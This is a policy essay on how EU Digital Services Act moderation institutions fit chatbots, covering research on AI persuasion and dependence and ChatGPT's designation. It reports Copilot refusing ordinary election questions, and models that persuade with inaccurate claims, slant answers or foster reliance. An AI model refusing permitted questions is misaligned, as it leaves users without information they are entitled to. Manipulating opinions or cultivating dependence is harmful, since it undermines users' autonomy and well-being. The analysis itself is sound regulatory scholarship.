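# Which Platform Content Moderation Institutions Fit Conversational AI, and Which Fail

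## What moderation institutions were built for, and how a chatbot conversation differs

Content moderation means finding material on an online service that breaks the law or the service's own rules, and doing something about it. It grew up around social media, where millions of people publish posts, pictures and videos that the provider (the company running the service) did not write and mostly has not read. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 law that governs much of this work in Europe, also defines the term around material that comes from users. The text from the Council of the EU defines content moderation as what providers do about illegal or rule-breaking information "provided by recipients of the service". The measures it lists range from demoting a post to closing the account behind it.

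With a chatbot such as ChatGPT, by contrast, the user types a message, the provider's language model writes the reply, and usually nobody else reads either. Regulators are nonetheless extending platform institutions to chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and the added duties apply from January 2027. How much those duties can achieve depends on what each institution needs to function.

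### The institutions and their four requirements

Under notice and takedown, someone reports an item, and the provider reviews it and either removes it or leaves it up. The DSA calls its version "notice and action". In a transparency report, which the DSA requires at least yearly, the provider lists the notices and official orders it received, the action it took and the decisions it reversed after complaints. Appeals let users contest those decisions, first with the company and then before an outside body. The best known is Meta's Oversight Board. According to its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Board's 20 members make binding decisions on individual pieces of content and give policy advice that Meta has to answer.

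Risk assessments and independent audits apply only to very large online platforms and very large online search engines (VLOPs and VLOSEs), which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Every year these companies must assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their service, including risks to elections, minors and mental well-being, and take measures against them. At least once a year, an outside auditor paid by the company checks whether it has met its DSA obligations and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

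Notices, appeals and oversight boards all work on items, and the wording of the DSA makes plain what that involves:

1. An identifiable item. A notice under Article 16 concerns "specific items of information" and should give the exact electronic location, such as a web address.
2. Someone who sees the item and has a reason to complain. Any person or organisation may send a notice, but somebody has to come across the material first. An automated filter can stand in for that person, though only for material its designers anticipated.
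3. A rule that the item breaks. The person reporting must explain why the material is illegal, and a provider that restricts a post must tell its author which law or which clause of the terms it relied on.
4. A remedy that acts on the item. The provider can remove it, make it less visible or suspend the account, and after a successful appeal it can put the item back.

One case in the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* has all four. Meta removed an educational Instagram video about the anatomy of the vulva. The user who posted it appealed, and the Board brought the appeal to Meta, which reviews posts against its own policies. Meta then restored the video behind a warning screen. Transparency reports depend indirectly on the same requirements, because they mostly count the results of this process. Their totals leave out harms that nobody reported and no filter flagged.

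Risk assessments do not depend on the four requirements, at least on paper. Article 34 requires the company to consider its algorithms, its terms, its data practices and how people use the service, and Article 35 lists design changes among the possible responses. A company could therefore identify a risk without pointing to a single offending post, though it may lack the evidence to identify the risk.

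Critics were dissatisfied with the item-based model before the chatbot boom. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argued that regulators and scholars wrongly picture moderation as a court that applies speech rules to one post after another. Because of the scale and speed of online speech, Douek wrote, adding more individual review produces "accountability theatre", while the most important decisions come before any single case. On social media this is an argument about priorities, since the posts still exist and people can still report them. Chatbots pose a more basic problem for the item-based model because some of the harms involve no post at all.

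### What changes in a conversation

The provider's own model writes half of the text in a chatbot conversation. Bassini and Palumbo note in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) that a social network stores what its users upload, while the user of a generative system supplies only the prompt. This difference causes trouble for the legal categories and changes when moderation has to happen. A platform can remove a post afterwards because the post exists independently. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) observe in *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* that generated text has to be prevented or redirected at the moment of creation, which makes the chatbot both "the creator and the censor". Providers do this by selecting training data, training the model further on preferred answers, writing a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with the user's message) and adding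 filters that block certain questions or replies. A user will probably notice an outright refusal more easily than an answer the provider has softened or slanted, which looks like any other answer.

A chatbot conversation also has no bystanders to report it, whereas a stranger, a rival or the person targeted can report a post on a public platform. People bring their health symptoms, legal strategies, money worries and relationship crises to chatbots, as *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes. They do so because the systems feel private, although nothing like professional secrecy applies. The exchange is hidden from the public and from anyone it mentions, but not necessarily from the provider, which commonly keeps the transcript.

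Answers also vary between users and between attempts, because models generate text partly at random. Providers' interventions vary too. For *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) put 100 election questions to Microsoft's Copilot in ten languages, twice each. On the questions about the 2024 European elections, Copilot's filter blocked 93% of attempts in English and 23% in Greek. Three months later, the researchers retried a smaller set of prompts and found by chance that the rate for English had dropped from 90% to 30%. The study covers refusals on one topic, so it offers little evidence of how much the substance of answers differs. Still, a complaint about "what the chatbot says" has to specify the user, the language and the month.

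Memory widens the differences, because many chatbots carry details from earlier conversations into later ones. An outsider who types the same question will not reproduce an answer that depends on months of another user's history.

Finally, effects can build up over weeks or longer. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, warn that reliance may develop gradually and go unrecognised as heavy use comes to seem normal. An earlier five-week experiment had found no measurable rise in self-reported dependence, so they returned to participants from it a year later. A moderator who reads one day's transcript sees a much shorter period.

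### Where dialogue does become public

Some of this material leaves the private conversation, and ordinary moderation can then act on it. Users publish transcripts through shared links and screenshots, and they post generated pictures and videos on social media. The Oversight Board has ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman by manipulating her likeness. In February 2026 the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators under the DSA, called for co-ordinated action on AI-generated child abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It also welcomed the investigation of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, according to MLex's *Co-ordinated action needed on AI chatbot risks, EU digital regulators say* (2026).

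Custom chatbots are another public surface. On Character.AI, a service where users design characters for others to talk to, new characters are public by default, and each has an overview page with details such as its number of interactions. While collecting material for *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), researchers found a character with the description "pedophile", which the site's keyword filter had not blocked, and reported it to the company. Ordinary notice and takedown fits this case because strangers can find the character's page and the company can delete the character. People's conversations with the character have no public page.

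Meta also briefly and accidentally made some users' prompts to its chatbot public, which, Çetin and colleagues note, gave researchers a rare direct look at how people use such tools. Transcripts that people publish on purpose are less informative because they tend to be funny or shocking. They can prove that a chatbot once gave a certain answer, but they are poor evidence of prevalence, the share of users or conversations in which something occurs.

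### Persuasion harm and dependence

Two kinds of harm fit the item-based model especially badly, and both have harmless neighbours.

A persuasion harm occurs when a chatbot changes what people believe or choose through deception or manipulation, or against their interests. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) separates process harms, which come from how the persuasion happens, from outcome harms, which come from its result. It holds that manipulation always involves a process harm because it damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, has transparent goals, leaves room for reflection, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the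 listener examines it.

Most influence is of that ordinary sort. A user who changes her mind about a tax proposal after reading sound arguments on both sides has not been harmed. Honest reasoning can still lead to outcome harm, as when a chatbot argues in good faith for an investment and the user loses his savings. The hard cases involve selective answers, in which every sentence may be true but whatever would have pointed the other way is left out. A reviewer who checks such an answer sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong.

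Dependence is reliance on a chatbot that a user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other people, activities or judgment. This definition is close to what Suh and colleagues call problematic AI use, a pattern of engagement that a person struggles to regulate and that interferes with the rest of life. The concept comes from research on gaming and smartphone use, which in turn drew on the diagnosis of addiction. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) measures emotional dependence, the attachment side, separately from problematic use, which covers preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms and loss of control. In the questionnaires in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), respondents say whether they could bear to lose access to the chatbot, whether they have tried to cut down and failed, whether they sleep too little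 because of it, and whether they have misled family or therapists about how much they use it. All of these items concern the respondent's life and feelings rather than the wording of a message.

Heavy use alone does not count as dependence. A programmer or a student may spend hours a day with a chatbot, on purpose and under control, and Suh and colleagues repeat an older warning from technology research against treating frequent use as a symptom. But the questionnaires may also miss people who are dependent. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on the existing scales. Participants associated dependence with constant use, the pull of efficiency and handing tasks over, and they worried about losing abilities. Some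 of the 74 may have used "dependent" loosely. Scales modelled on addiction may also overlook the loss of judgment that comes with delegating everything. The definition used here includes that loss, but only where the user also finds the habit hard to reduce.

### Three cases

Three invented cases make the problem concrete enough to run each institution on it.

In case A, a chatbot falsely tells many users that a named head teacher once stole school funds. The wording varies between conversations, and some answers add a conviction and a date. The head teacher has never used the chatbot.

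In case B, a user spends four months consulting a chatbot about everything, including meals, a quarrel at work and how to answer a friend's invitation. The replies are polite and mostly sensible, and no message breaks a rule. He stops seeing his friends. He tries twice to use the chatbot less and fails, and he does not mention this in any conversation.

In case C, a provider updates its model, and over the following weeks support for one view on a contested question rises by a few percentage points among millions of users. Suppose that ten million people use the chatbot and that support rises from 50% to 53%, with nobody moving the other way. Then 5.3 million users hold the view, and 300,000 of them, about one in eighteen, hold it because of the update. Nobody, including the users themselves, can tell which 300,000. It is also unclear whether the update caused harm. The shift is ordinary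 influence if the new model simply presents better evidence, but it is a persuasion harm if the model omits one side.

Something like the first half of case C has happened. Asked about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Grok answered misinformation on 10 July 2025 and low birth rates a day later. Çetin and colleagues attribute the switch to new system prompts from xAI, Grok's developer. People noticed because the answer flipped, but it is unclear whether the change affected anyone's opinion. Smaller slants are harder to spot. The Oversight Board asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of the requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about freer ones, a difference that a user who gets one refusal can't see.

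| Requirement | Case A: false accusation | Case B: four months of reliance | Case C: shift after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable item | Many answers in different words, each in a separate transcript | A long history in which no message stands out | None; the effect appears only when someone compares groups |
| Someone who sees it and has reason to complain | The head teacher has the reason but cannot see the answers; users see them and may believe them | The user sees everything and may be content; his friends notice the change but cannot read the transcript | No individual user can tell |
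| Rule that it breaks | Defamation law, in many countries | None | Perhaps none, if every answer is accurate |
| Remedy that acts on the item | Deleting old answers does not stop new ones | Deleting messages leaves the habit in place | Only a change to the model would help |

Some policy advice already starts from the bottom row. The *Supplementary Report* (2026) on AI chatbots, written for Virginia's lawmakers, recommends that legislation target design features rather than content and require enough transparency to build the evidence public oversight would need.

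## How persuasion and dependence have been measured

In case C nobody can name the users whose opinions the update changed, and in case B no message stands out. Researchers have still measured both kinds of effect, persuasion mostly through experiments and dependence through both experiments and long-running surveys. The data they had to collect to detect these effects is a fair guide to what a detection mechanism would need.

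### How far a conversation moves opinion

In the standard persuasion experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot for a few minutes and then rate the statement again. Researchers randomly assign them either to a model instructed to argue for the statement or to a control group that hears no such argument. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

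Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran this experiment on 76,977 British adults with 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Across conditions, they moved ratings by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who were initially opposed. Reading a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved ratings by 6.1 points, and talking with the model moved them about three points more. At most 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, so dropout is very unlikely to explain the results.

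Some features that people worry about made little difference to how persuasive the model was. Giving it personal information about the user added 0.43 points, and using ten times as much computing power to train it added about 1.6. Telling it to supply facts and evidence mattered more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive.

The result closest to case C comes from a comparison of two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues believe are the same size. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of its training. An update can therefore change how persuasive a model is. Both versions were instructed to persuade, though, so the comparison does not show that either would push a view unprompted.

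Experiments on elections give similar results. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), participants talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that a conversation of about six minutes shifted support by nearly four points out of 100 in the US trials, more than campaigns usually get from a video advertisement. David Rand, one of the researchers, gave Scientific American a lower figure of a couple of points and called it "not a huge effect".

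### Accuracy and the number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When instructed to supply information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that in the election studies, chatbots gave less reliable facts when supporting right-wing positions.

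The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than whether those claims were false. Falsehood does not seem to have added to the effect. When the researchers instructed one model to use invented information, it made false claims more often, but its effect on opinion did not grow.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found the same pattern when they compared models with people. Their human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, had paid time for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved ratings by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. When the researchers had a model write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared.

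Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners could not tell them apart, as the share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the other side had made things up. A fact-checking filter would catch deception, but it might leave most of the shift in opinion unchanged.

The effect appeared in behaviour as well as ratings. In one of the 2026 experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

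### Persistence, and whether a shift is a harm

Most of the shift in political opinion fades. In the 2025 British study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the election experiments, roughly a third remained after more than a month, according to a summary of Lin and colleagues. In the longest follow-up, from the 2026 experiments, 2,782 people rated the same statements again five to ten months later. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues also could not detect any effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

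A remaining effect of 1.9 points is small for one person, but it came from a single conversation. Earlier studies had mostly measured the immediate shift after one exposure, so participants in *Talk2AI* (2026), one of the few datasets to cover repeated conversations, discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks. It is still unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or each conversation merely renews the same effect.

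Other effects have faded less, at least over two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a chatbot argued for more lenient moral judgements. Average ratings of immorality fell from 7.5 to 7.1 right after the chat and were 7.0 at the follow-up, while control ratings hardly changed. Lasting change can also be welcome. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that, among 400 participants, a reflective conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the gain was as large after 14 days as on the first day.

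Harmful and beneficial shifts look alike in such data because both are differences between average scores. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a way to tell them apart. Randomly assigned participants discuss policy proposals with one of six models, and the researchers compare the changes in their views with those from Deliberative Polls, where ordinary citizens discuss an issue with balanced information. A model that moves people in the same direction as a balanced discussion gives less cause for concern. This standard would be useful for case C if someone had already held a Deliberative Poll on the question.

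None of these experiments studied ordinary chatbot use. The researchers chose the topic, and in the election studies participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. Conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues think is hard to reproduce without paying people. These conditions suggest that the effects are smaller in real life. Frequent use and long familiarity with one chatbot could make them larger, and nobody can yet quantify the decrease or the increase.

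### Four weeks with a chatbot

The best-known experiment on dependence is a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The trial randomly assigned them to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an expressive one, and separately to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), contact with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence and problematic use.

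*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports in its revised abstract that the assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, regardless of their assigned condition. In the first version of the paper, each additional standard deviation of daily use was associated with 0.10 points more emotional dependence on a five-point scale and 0.03 points more loneliness. These differences are small, but participants used the chatbot for an average of only five minutes a day and began with little emotional dependence.

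That first version had also reported less dependence among voice users, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. But voice users spent more time with it, so the adjustment compared people whom random assignment had not made alike. Randomisation supports comparisons between whole groups, but not between people sorted by something they did after assignment.

The link between heavy use and loneliness has the same weakness. Long chats may make people lonelier, lonely people may chat for longer, and a lost job or a break-up may cause both. Participants ended the month slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues accept that holidays or the season could explain these changes.

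Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to establishing causation by varying the model's manner. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, so that some versions were cold and formal while others joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in the relationship. British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On scales from 0 to 100, users of the warmer versions reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended and 2.7 points more reliance. Users rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

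This is a randomised comparison, an experiment that assigns people by chance to different versions of a system, so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the version. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible offsetting benefit to psychological or social health. Their result does not establish dependence as defined here, because sadness at parting does not show that a user has tried and failed to cut down or has given up other people for the chatbot. Much of the increase in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The contrast with the OpenAI and MIT trial may be due to the treatment, since Kirk and colleagues tested versions ranging from deliberately distant to deliberately affectionate.

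An ordinary assistant can have some of this effect too. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), participants who talked about personal or freely chosen topics became substantially more inclined to seek emotional support from AI, even though they were not using companion apps and the model was not instructed to act as a supporter.

### A year, and the people who drop out

Surveys can follow people for longer than experiments, but without random assignment. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four Western countries four times over a year. When people's social use of chatbots increased, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did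 not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed American users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart. People who were more involved with the chatbots at the start tended to remain so, and continued involvement was associated with lower well-being. The indirect associations were tiny, between 0.02 and 0.03 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of earlier involvement, and early involvement had no significant direct link with later well-being. Less time with other people in person explained most of the pattern statistically. But the second survey measured both in-person time and continued chatbot use, so the study cannot show which changed first.

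*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as interacting with another person and more than watching YouTube videos. Over a week, users felt less lonely after each use. These reductions are momentary and could occur without any improvement over a year. *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared daily contact over a longer period and found that texting a random stranger reduced loneliness more than texting the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant positive or negative effect on social health or relationships after three weeks.

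Averages may hide opposite effects on different people. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study by Yuan and colleagues in which users of AI companions said they received emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations, while a comparison of social media posts found more signs of distress among them. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions.

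| Study | Participants | Length | What chance decided | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 enrolled, 981 in the final sample | 4 weeks | Text or voice; kind of topic | No significant effect of either |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, of whom 89% finished | 4 weeks | How warm the model was | More sadness at parting, no health benefit |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Use of a companion chatbot | No significant social effect |
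| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 | 12 months | Nothing | More use, then more loneliness, on one of two measures |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 at first, 439 a year later | 12 months | Nothing | Very small link between continued use and lower well-being |

Two of these studies lost more than 60% of their initial participants. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, this was partly because the researchers excluded people who skipped tasks or surveys. Zhang and colleagues lost most of theirs because the participants had left the recruitment website. People who were heavy users at the start were less likely to return than light users, so the follow-up under-represents the group of greatest interest. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured, but acknowledge that this cannot account for unmeasured differences.

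### Why one message is too little

A persuasion effect is the difference between what a user thinks after a conversation and what she would have thought without it. No record can show what she would have thought, so researchers compare group averages instead. If they randomly assign users to the old or new model, the groups are otherwise alike on average, and the difference in their average opinion estimates the effect of the update. Comparing all users before and after the update is weaker because the news also changes opinions.

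A researcher needs about 4,350 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting case C's three-point shift at the usual 5% significance level, and about 39,000 on each to detect a one-point shift. A provider with millions of users has enough people, but a university paying participants will struggle to recruit that many. Both must also ask people for their opinion afterwards, since users seldom volunteer it in a chat.

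The number of checkable claims per conversation predicted persuasive effect very well across the conditions of the 2026 study, and a machine can count those claims. The count is informative as an average over many conversations. But a single reply full of facts may be propaganda or a good answer to a homework question, and the count does not show whether the reader's opinion changed or in which direction.

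Signs of dependence appear in a single user's history over time. A request for help with an invitation looks the same in the first month as in the fourth, even if by then the user asks for help more often, with more of his life, and has stopped doing other things. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Automated classifiers labelled conversations that showed signs such as pet names or requests for support. For each user with at least 14 days of use, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that showed a given sign. Most users' lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group's sloped upwards.

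An average over all users would have missed that group. Suppose one user in fifty becomes more dependent by a full point on a five-point scale, and everyone else stays the same. The average rises by 0.02 points, far too little to detect in a trial of a thousand people. Yet among ten million users, 200,000 would have become more dependent. The rarest and gravest outcomes, such as the deaths that prompted several lawsuits, are even harder to detect this way.

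The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in users' lives caused the increases. Attributing the increases to a version of the model would require randomly assigning users to different versions, following each user long enough to detect dependence, and comparing how many in each group show an increase.

Logs cover only part of a user's history. Zhang and colleagues learned how much time participants spent with other people by asking them, and Fang and colleagues learned about failed attempts to cut down the same way. Some users say in a single message that they cannot stop, and a filter could catch those messages, but it would not catch the man in case B.

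Outside researchers also may not know when the product they are studying has changed. Zhang and colleagues could not establish whether Character.AI had altered its models or moderation during their study, so they could not tell whether any such change had affected their participants.

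## Whether the law treats a chatbot as a platform

In the EU, how much a provider must find out and disclose about its product's effects depends on the service's legal category. The Digital Services Act defines its categories mainly by what a service does with information that other people supply. A chatbot fits these categories badly because it mostly produces the information itself.

### The DSA's categories

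The DSA applies only to intermediary services, which come in three kinds. A "mere conduit" carries users' information across a network, a "caching" service keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery, and a "hosting" service stores information that users supply, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes the information available to the public at the user's request. Email and private messaging are not online platforms, because the sender chooses a limited number of recipients.

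The text from the Council of the EU separately defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and "returns results in any format". A platform or search engine that reaches the threshold of 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, joins the top tier once the European Commission designates it.

| Category | Main duties it brings | Does ChatGPT belong? |
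|---|---|---|
| Any intermediary service | Contact points, clear terms, yearly reports on content moderation | Yes, at least for search |
| Hosting service | Notice and action, reasons for restrictions, reports to the police of suspected threats to life | Disputed; probably for what users store |
| Online platform | Complaints system, outside dispute settlement, no manipulative interfaces, protection of minors | At most for public custom chatbots |
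| Online search engine | Publication of user numbers | Yes, at least when it searches the web |
| Very large platform or search engine | Risk assessment and mitigation, independent audit, advertising archive, data for vetted researchers | Yes, as a search engine |

A large social network has nearly all of these duties because it counts as an intermediary, a host and a platform as well as a very large platform. A search engine can reach the top tier without being a platform. ChatGPT therefore gets the heaviest duties but does not automatically get those in the middle of the table.

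One of the missing duties, Article 25, bears directly on persuasion. It forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 28 requires platforms to protect minors. Neither article mentions search engines. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists Article 28's ban on profiling minors for advertisements among the rules that come with designation, but that ban is also addressed to online platforms. A very large search engine has to assess and reduce its risks to minors and to mental well-being, but this duty doesn't ban specific practices outright. Even if Article 25 did apply, it would leave gaps, because it exempts practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

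### Moderation when the model is the author

The DSA's definition of content moderation, in Article 3(t), is about information that users provide. It fits when a provider suspends an account because its owner asked for help committing fraud. But training, system prompts and output filters act on text that the provider's own model writes.

The DSA's definition of moderation covers activities aimed "in particular" at users' illegal or rule-breaking material, and a regulator could read "in particular" broadly. However, the measures it lists all concern users' information or accounts. Even blocking a user's question does not always fit the definition. Copilot refused election questions that were neither illegal nor, as far as anyone could tell, against Microsoft's terms, so those refusals were not obviously moderation in the DSA's sense.

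Article 14 requires a provider's terms to explain restrictions, Article 15 requires yearly reports, and Article 17 requires a host to give its users reasons, but all three duties cover only information that users provide. If a provider retrains its model to avoid a subject, or to present only one side of it, none of these articles clearly obliges the provider to tell anyone. In case C, the update that shifts opinion would be a product change rather than a moderation decision.

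Text written by a model can still be illegal content, which the DSA defines as any information that breaks EU or national law, whoever wrote it. The false accusation in case A could qualify. The provider could not rely on the DSA's protection from liability, which covers only information that users supply. Recital 18, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the DSA's articles, expressly excludes information that comes from the provider itself. The head teacher would still have to win under national defamation law, because losing the protection does not in itself make a provider liable.

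The risk assessments under Article 34 do not depend on who wrote the text, because a model's answers are part of how a chatbot functions. Designation therefore matters much more for chatbots than it did for social networks, which already had extensive duties without it.

### The designation of ChatGPT

OpenAI reported 120.4 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025. European Commission officials then spent most of a year deciding whether a chatbot could be a search engine. In *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, Agence Europe cites an unnamed Commission source who said ChatGPT resembled a search engine because it can send a user to a website on request. The source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

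The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, the first time it had put an AI chatbot in the top tier. OpenAI had by then declared 159.1 million monthly users. That figure covers the six months to March 2026 and counts only the search function, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that the number has since risen to about 185.6 million for the six months to September.

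The European Commission briefly explains its reasoning in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, including by searching the web, and concludes that ChatGPT is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. The legal definition supports this classification because it allows results "in any format", which includes a written answer with links. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) also cites a recital in the EU's AI Act, which describes one way of providing a search engine as a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into a single answer.

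*ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not contest the label and said it was preparing to comply. Press reports put the deadline between the end of November and the end of January, while the Commission's date is January 2027, four months after it notified the company. The Commission will supervise ChatGPT with the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, and fines for breaches can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

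### Conversations without a web search

Besides using ChatGPT to search the web, people ask it to comment on a draft, talk through a quarrel or keep them company, and the model can answer from its training alone. It is unclear whether the designation covers those conversations, where dependence seems most likely to develop.

An OpenAI spokesperson told PYMNTS, for *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA", a narrow wording that refers only to search. Recital 15 gives some support to applying the DSA to search alone, because where the DSA covers only some of a company's services, its rules apply only to those. This argument works only if search and chat are separate services rather than two functions of one service.

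The Commission's wording is broader but not decisive. It designated "ChatGPT" rather than "ChatGPT search", and called the whole system "hybrid". It also said it would gain powers to investigate "the functionalities behind these services and, where applicable, any related system". Ordinary chat could be one of those functionalities or a related system, but by writing "where applicable" the Commission avoided committing itself to either.

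In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) develop the second possibility. Article 34(1) requires a designated company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and they see a case for treating the chat function as such a system. Even if the chat function does not qualify, they argue, the assessment must examine how the underlying model is designed and trained, because the model affects which sources a search answer uses and how it presents them.

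The fallback argument is easier to defend, and it would partly address case C. A slant that came from training could show up in answers with and without a search, so an assessment of the search answers might find it. The argument would help much less with case B, because studying how a model ranks news sites doesn't show whether a man has stopped seeing his friends.

Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They consider this consistent with the treatment of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking component and not its messaging. But the Snapchat designation seems to help OpenAI more than the Commission, since it shows that one part of an app can be in the top tier while another is outside it. WhatsApp is similar. PPC Land reports that the Commission designated it in January 2026 because Channels, its public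 broadcasting feature, had 51.7 million users.

The comparison has limits. The DSA keeps private messaging out of the platform category because it takes place between people the sender has chosen, and that reason doesn't carry over to a chatbot conversation, which involves no other person. The boundary is also harder to draw, because a WhatsApp user can see whether she is reading a channel or a private message, but ChatGPT, as Olaizola Rosenblat points out, can search without being asked and may do so for one reply and not the next. If the man in case B asks which restaurants are open tonight and then how to turn down a friend's invitation, the narrow reading would require OpenAI to assess the first answer but let it ignore the second, although he relies on both.

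Lorente and Gardhouse would avoid the problem by treating ChatGPT as a search engine even when it does not search. They argue that a model trained on much of the internet stores what it has learned in its parameters, and that retrieving this knowledge serves the same purpose as looking it up in an index. This is a reasonable description of why people use chatbots but a strained reading of the DSA, because the definition requires searches of websites, and a model answering from its parameters does not search any. The rule for counting a search engine's users also refers to people who have seen "information indexed and presented" on the service. Lorente and Gardhouse concede that the reference to indexing is a difficulty for their argument.

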